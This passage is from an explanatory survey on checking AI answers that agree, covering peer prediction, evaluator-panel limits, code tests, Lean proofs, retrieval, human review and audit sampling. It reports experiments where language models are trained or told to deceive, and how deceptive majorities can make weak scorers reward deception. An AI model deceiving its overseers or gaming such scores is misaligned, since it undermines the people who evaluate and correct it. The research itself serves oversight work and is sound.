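### Peer prediction

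The methods above combine answers, while peer prediction scores each answer by how well it helps to predict the others. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it for human respondents in 2005. Many versions don't ask respondents to predict anything, unlike the Bayesian Truth Serum, which belongs to the same family.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models, which take three roles:

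- The source is the model whose answer gets the score.
- The target is another model that has answered the same question.
- The expert is a model, often a much smaller one, that estimates how likely the target's answer is.

The score is

log Pr(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

Suppose the question is which mutant protein the drug Sotorasib acts on, and the target model has answered G12C. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives G12C a probability of 20 percent. If the source also answers G12C and the expert raises the probability to 60 percent, the source scores log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If the source answers G12D and the expert lowers the probability to 10 percent, the source scores log(0.1/0.2), or −0.69. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target, and the scores are added up.

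The answers are passages of reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words long. The expert's prompt includes three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, as a small sample of how the two models' answers are related. A program then calculates the probability that the expert assigns to the target's actual text, with and without the source's answers in the prompt.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a participant's best strategy if the other participants are honest too and everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers relate. A second theorem doesn't require shared beliefs but does require a large and varied pool of participants and experts. In both theorems, an honest answer is the answer the participant privately holds. A model that has learned a myth is therefore honest when it repeats the myth, and the theorems don't guarantee that its answer is true.

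### How well it resists deception

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions covering 85 subjects. In one experiment, they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

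Qiu and colleagues also gave copies of the same model either honest or deceptive instructions and checked whether the scores distinguished the two groups. The scores did this better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and the method still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Their explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so an honest source helps it a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of damage. A judge's direct verdicts were worse than random against deceptive models 5 to 20 times larger than the judge.

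The relationship with size is less consistent across individual pairings. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on the pairing. The highest figure came from an expert almost five times larger than the participants, and the lowest from an expert less than half their size.

Qiu and colleagues found a more serious problem when they changed the number of deceptive participants. An expert with 7 billion parameters gave honest answers higher scores when one of the four participants was deceptive, but gave deceptive answers higher scores when two or three were. An expert with 360 million parameters still mostly gave honest answers higher scores, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

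### Does the score track the truth?

Detecting deception is an indirect test of detecting consistent errors, because those errors are usually not attempts to deceive. Qiu and colleagues also correlated the scores with whether each answer was correct. The table compares peer prediction with asking the same model to grade the answer directly.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
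|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction beats direct grading when the expert is very small. With the largest expert, however, right answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are low even for useful scores, and that the correlation rises to 0.50 when they average scores and accuracy by subject. The use of a right-or-wrong outcome could explain a low correlation, but not a negative one.

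The correlation between average score and accuracy varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. These results are more troubling for detecting shared errors, because popular misconceptions are mostly about general knowledge.

### When source, target and expert share a misconception

Suppose the target wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the expert, which has learned the same error, gives that answer a 90 percent probability in advance. A source that also answers 1942 might raise this probability to 97 percent and score log(0.97/0.9), or 0.07. A source that correctly answers 1941 might lower it to 60 percent and score log(0.6/0.9), or −0.41. The right answer gets the lower score even though all the models are honest.

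Qiu and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a well-informed source can help to predict less informed ones, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. For example, a source might write that the answer is 1941 but that many people say 1942. The expert's probability for 1942 could then stay at 90 percent or even rise. The source gets this benefit only if it mentions the error, rather than just giving the right date, and the expert applies the remark to the target.

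Qiu and colleagues also checked whether peer prediction only rewards similarity to the majority. They used participants from different model families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and the method still worked. But models told to deceive can each invent a different falsehood, so their answers predict one another poorly, whereas models that share a misconception give the same false answer and predict one another very well. The study didn't test shared misconceptions separately, and its theorems don't cover collusion, the closest deliberate equivalent.

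Using one model's repeated samples as both source and target would have the same blind spot as any other agreement check.

### Errors that no scores can reveal

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this limit for panels of models that give answers numerical scores. They write each model's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the model's usual offset for the question, and an error that depends on the answer.

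Suppose three judges with no offset give an answer 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. If its true quality is 8, their errors are 0, 0 and −1. If its true quality is 5, their errors are 3, 3 and 2. Both cases produce the same scores, and so the same disagreement between the judges. Adding any amount h to the true quality and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. A statistic calculated from the scores alone therefore can't detect an error that all the judges share, however many answers they have graded.

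Their formulas show what disagreement does measure. If the shared error has variance V and each of J judges also has an independent error with variance U, then

variance of the panel's average error = V + U/J

expected disagreement = U(J − 1)/J.

With four judges and U at 1, the expected disagreement is 0.75 whatever V is. But the variance of the average error is 0.25 if V is 0 and 1.25 if V is 1, so we can't tell from the disagreement which is true.

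Afrin and Shihab allow two solutions, either evidence from outside the panel or further assumptions about the errors. The Dawid–Skene method and Ai and colleagues' weights use the second by assuming that errors are independent, but shared errors violate that assumption. Assumptions matter even for ranking models. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that pass-or-fail scores from weak judges can reveal the true ranking under mild assumptions, but that scores with three or more levels may not.

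In a practical test, Afrin and Shihab had five judges score 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 school maths problems. Averaging the judges' scores picked a correct solution for 10.0 percent of the problems, and the best weighting rule did so for 10.8 percent, a difference well within chance. About 37 percent of the problems had at least one correct candidate. The solutions came from a very small model that was rarely right, so weighting might help more with a stronger model.

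An outside measure of quality can resolve this problem, but it has its own errors. Afrin and Shihab show that random error in the measure looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. A second outside measure makes the two distinguishable if its errors are unrelated to those of the first measure and the judges, so they recommend combining different mechanisms, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who build the outside measure share the judges' biases, the correction will be wrong with no sign that it is. The paper offers a way to estimate this contamination, but every real panel it tested failed the preliminary check the estimate requires.

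## What can evidence from outside the models add?

A verifier provides evidence about an answer beyond the models' votes, such as a test run of a program, a proof checker's result or a retrieved document. When the models answer two questions unanimously, the votes can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, but a verifier can pass one and reject the other.

The value of a pass depends on how often right and wrong answers get one:

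odds of being right after a pass = odds before × (share of right answers that pass) / (share of wrong answers that pass).

In the earlier example, a model gave unanimous answers to 65 questions, 56 of them right and 9 wrong, so the odds that a unanimous answer is right are about 6 to 1. Suppose a verifier passes 95 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. The odds for an answer that passes are then about 30 to 1, which means that 97 percent of the answers that pass are right. But if the verifier makes the same mistakes as the model, it might pass 95 percent of the wrong answers too, and the odds would stay at about 6 to 1. A developer therefore needs to know how often a verifier passes unanimous errors in particular, because its average over all errors can hide a high rate on these.

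Rejecting a wrong answer also doesn't provide a right one. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 answers to each of 128 problems from the MATH set. Depending on the model, the most common answer was wrong on 4 to 26 percent of the problems, and on those problems a single wrong answer made up 65 to 87 percent of the wrong responses. An exact checker would reject that answer every time, but if all the samples contain the same mistake, it has no right answer to choose.

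### Running code

Running a program checks what it does on particular inputs. Suppose a model writes a function to identify leap years, and in every sample the function accepts any year divisible by 4. A test on 1900, which wasn't a leap year, exposes the error even though every sample shares it.

But a test covers only the inputs someone tries. This function is wrong for three years in every 400, so a test on 100 random years would miss the bug about 47 percent of the time (0.9925 to the hundredth power). If the same model writes the tests, they may wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year, and the faulty function would then pass.

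*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), a study of a benchmark built from software vulnerabilities, reports an error shared by language models that a test run could reveal. In two rounds of review, the models judged one task's materials inconsistent, citing a remaining defect. But no input triggers that defect in the fixed version of the program, and human reviewers caught the mistake. This single case doesn't show how many confident coding errors tests would catch.

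### Checking proofs

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. The checking relies on a small trusted program called the kernel, but users can also export a proof and check it independently, as Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026). Independent checks are a sensible precaution because the kernel has had at least one bug that affected its soundness, the guarantee that nobody can prove a false statement.

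A checked proof establishes that a formal statement is true, regardless of what any number of models would have answered, but not that the statement is the one the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean covers all the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. No proof of this false version can pass the check. A misstatement that is true but easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because its proof will pass.

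Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, nobody is known to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the theorem's 26 exceptional cases.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code, so the withdrawals aren't a failure of proof checking. It's unclear from the accounts of the withdrawal whether the model would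 make the same sign error on every attempt.

About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, but the code didn't always verify the paper's main result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised formal versions of "many of the proofs". Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

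Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By mid-November nobody had checked this systematically, although Xena saw no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. Anyone relying on one of these papers should first check which statement the code proves.

### Retrieving documents

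Most factual questions have no proof or test, but a search may find a document that contradicts a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested this directly on unanimous answers to medical questions. (They are a different team from Wang, Wei and colleagues, who introduced self-consistency.)

1. They sampled eight answers per question and kept the questions on which all eight matched.
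2. The model wrote search queries designed to find evidence against its own answer.
3. It answered eight more times with the retrieved documents in the prompt and an instruction to play devil's advocate.
4. The answer counted as flipped if a majority no longer chose it.

With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, counter-evidence flipped 14.0 to 26.5 percent of the wrong unanimous answers on three question sets, but only 3.3 to 5.5 percent of the right ones. The effect came from the content of the documents. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the devil's-advocate instruction without documents flipped none of the 746 unanimous answers, and irrelevant documents flipped only 1 percent of the wrong ones.

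However, most of the errors remained. Of those 746 answers, 100 were wrong, and only 12 of these flipped with the documents and a neutral instruction. About 23 right answers (3.6 percent) also flipped, so about two thirds of the alarms were false. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers more often, flipping 54 percent of its wrong answers but up to 28 percent of its right ones.

A finer score, the share of the eight new answers that kept the original one, had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73 across all the models and question sets. This is better than any vote can do on unanimous answers, but still modest. The check also takes time, a median of 114 seconds per question on MedQA, compared with 72 seconds to generate the original answers.

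Retrieval's main weakness is that the source may contain the same misconception as the model. If a model learned a myth from web pages, a web search may return those pages and so confirm the error. Even scholarly sources can be wrong. According to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu's team at the University of Tennessee asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

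Citations are becoming less reliable as evidence too. An analysis led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, covered by Retraction Watch, found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A program that checks whether a cited paper exists may now find a made-up one in another paper's reference list. It is safer to look for the cited paper itself, and to search sources whose errors have different causes from the model's, such as official drug labels or a court's own records.

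### Verifiers trained on labelled answers

A trained verifier learns from answers people have marked right or wrong, then scores new ones. These labels are outside evidence, but they concern past questions, so the verifier helps only if new errors resemble old ones. Tan and colleagues' hidden-state probes, for example, did worse on a question set they hadn't been trained on.

Wang and colleagues trained a different kind of verifier on records of how the answers came to agree. When the eight answers differed, their system searched for documents and asked again, for up to eight rounds. The verifier used 34 features of this process, such as how often the leading answer changed. On MedQA it detected wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.51 for agreement in the last round, by which point nearly all the answers matched. But first-round agreement alone scored 0.68, so the training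 added little.

They also used marked answers to choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate among accepted answers below a target. The target was 15 percent, which the unanimous MedQA answers already met, since 13.4 percent of them were wrong. The method accepted 55 percent of these answers on average and cut the error rate by about a third, to 9.0 percent.

When Wang and colleagues pooled marked answers from MedQA and a second medical set, the method couldn't certify any answers because the two sets had different error rates. Training a verifier requires marked examples from the kind of question it will check, as well as examples of unanimous errors. On MedQA, someone would have to mark 746 unanimous answers to find 100 such errors.

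### Human review

People can check answers that no program can, and Kohli's comparison suggests that human mistakes are more varied than those of models. But a reviewer who sees a confident wrong answer may adopt it. Wang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when they saw wrong suggestions from a language model, despite their training in AI literacy.

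Reviewers should therefore reach their own answer before they see the models'. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models know their own abilities, hid the automated scores from the person auditing its labels. The auditor disagreed with 42 of 420 labels but later attributed only one of those disagreements to a labelling error. The same person judged the labels and reconciled the disagreements, so that figure depends heavily on one opinion. Human judgement also varies. When five people rated 600 items without seeing the automated scores, all five agreed on 85.5 percent of them.

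Agreement between reviewers is itself an agreement check. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in reasoning about audio, two people reviewed 200 items on which two language models had agreed. *AudioProcessBench* reports that the two people agreed with each other on more than 95 percent of error positions, and takes this as a sign that the models' labels are reliable. Their agreement is better evidence that the task was clear than that the labels are reliable. How often the reviewers overturned the models would be more relevant.

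### Auditing the answers that everyone accepts

A team that accepts answers when the answers agree should have people check a random sample of the accepted ones for correctness. Checking only the disputed answers would miss errors that are repeated in every answer, since these cause no disagreement.

*An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) offers a useful comparison, though it sorts records by confidence instead of agreement. It audited 293 random records that an AI agent had labelled, along with all 35 records with a low-confidence label. On the random records, reviewers mostly added labels the agent had missed (136 added, 30 removed). On the low-confidence records, they mostly removed labels. Checking only the low-confidence records would have given the wrong idea of the agent's usual mistakes.

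The arithmetic of an audit is simple. If a share p of the accepted answers is wrong, the chance that n random ones contain no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the error rate p is 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in n = 300 answers is 4.9 percent. An audit that finds none in 300 answers therefore puts the error rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This upper limit is approximately 3/n. If the audit finds errors, the limit is higher, as the table shows.

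| Accepted answers audited | Limit if no errors | Limit if one error | Limit if three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

*SynthAVE* (2026) describes a system for labelling products in online shops. A person audited 100 labels on which all 21 model judges agreed and overturned none. Of 300 labels on which the judges were split, the person overturned 12, or 4 percent. Finding no errors in 100 unanimous labels is encouraging, but it is compatible with an error rate of up to 3 percent.

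In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, reviewers rechecked 90 of the 1,400 labels on which two rounds of language models had agreed, and changed two. Both were among 25 labels sampled from a group of 149, so the estimated error rate over all 1,400 is (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85 percent. The paper rightly does not present this as an upper limit. The reviewers found no errors among 40 labels sampled from the group with no reported inconsistency, but a sample of that size only puts the group's error rate below about 7 percent.

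These limits assume that the auditor makes no mistakes. If the auditor misses a third of the errors, a clean audit of 300 puts the error rate below about 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent. An auditor who shares the models' misconception will miss that error every time, so a larger sample won't help.

An audit also covers only the kinds of question in its sample. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 13.4 percent of unanimous answers were wrong on MedQA, but 79 percent were wrong on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions. Suppose one in a thousand questions a service receives is of this expert-level kind. A random audit of 300 answers would have a 74 percent chance of including none of them, so it could find no errors without having tested any. A team needs a new audit when the questions or the model changes.

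### Could predicted consensus show which answers to check?

A random audit measures the error rate but finds few of the errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggested a more targeted approach, which is to treat a model's prediction that other models will agree as a warning flag. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* also suggests that agreement may be a useful warning sign, but there seems to be no published test of the flag.

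I doubt that the flag would work well alone, because models should also predict consensus on easy questions they get right. Suppose predicted consensus is high on exactly the 65 questions with unanimous answers in the earlier example. The flag would then send all 65 answers to be checked, of which 14 percent would be errors, and skip the 35 disputed answers, of which 60 percent would be errors. To be useful, it would have to pick out the unanimous answers that are most likely to be wrong.

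That would be easy to test on answers with known labels. A random sample of 100 of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers would contain about 13 errors. If the 100 answers with the highest predicted consensus contained 30 errors, the flag would be worth using.

The closest existing work uses models' actual votes to look for mistakes in an answer key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) flagged 23.9 percent of the items in MMStar, a set of questions about images, as possible conflicts between the key and a consensus of three models. It uses unanimous votes to decide which items people should review first, not as proof, because when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 percent by chance.

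### What each policy costs

Suppose the model in the earlier example answers 10,000 questions. Its answers are unanimous on 6,500 questions, and it gets 900 of these wrong. Its answers differ on the other 3,500, and it gets 2,100 of these wrong. Reviewers take five minutes per answer and correct every error they see.

| Policy | Answers checked | Reviewers' time | Errors left | Estimated error rate of agreed answers |
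|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 10,000 | 833 hours | 0 | Exact |
| Check only disputed answers | 3,500 | 292 hours | 900 | None |
| Check disputed answers and 300 random agreed ones | 3,800 | 317 hours | About 860 | 14%, give or take 4 points |

Checking only the disputed answers removes 70 percent of the errors with 35 percent of the work, but the team cannot know that 900 remain. Checking the random sample as well takes another 25 hours and corrects only about 40 more errors, but the team learns that about one in seven of its agreed answers is wrong and can decide whether to check the rest. If the sample had contained no errors, the team would have had much better reason to accept the remaining 6,200 answers.

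The team needs more checks if it wants a separate limit on the error rate for each kind of question. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent for each of ten kinds takes at least 3,000 checks of agreed answers, almost as many as the disputed answers need. Where tests or formal proofs exist, a program can check all 10,000 answers, and reviewers can focus on whether the tests and formal statements are the right ones.
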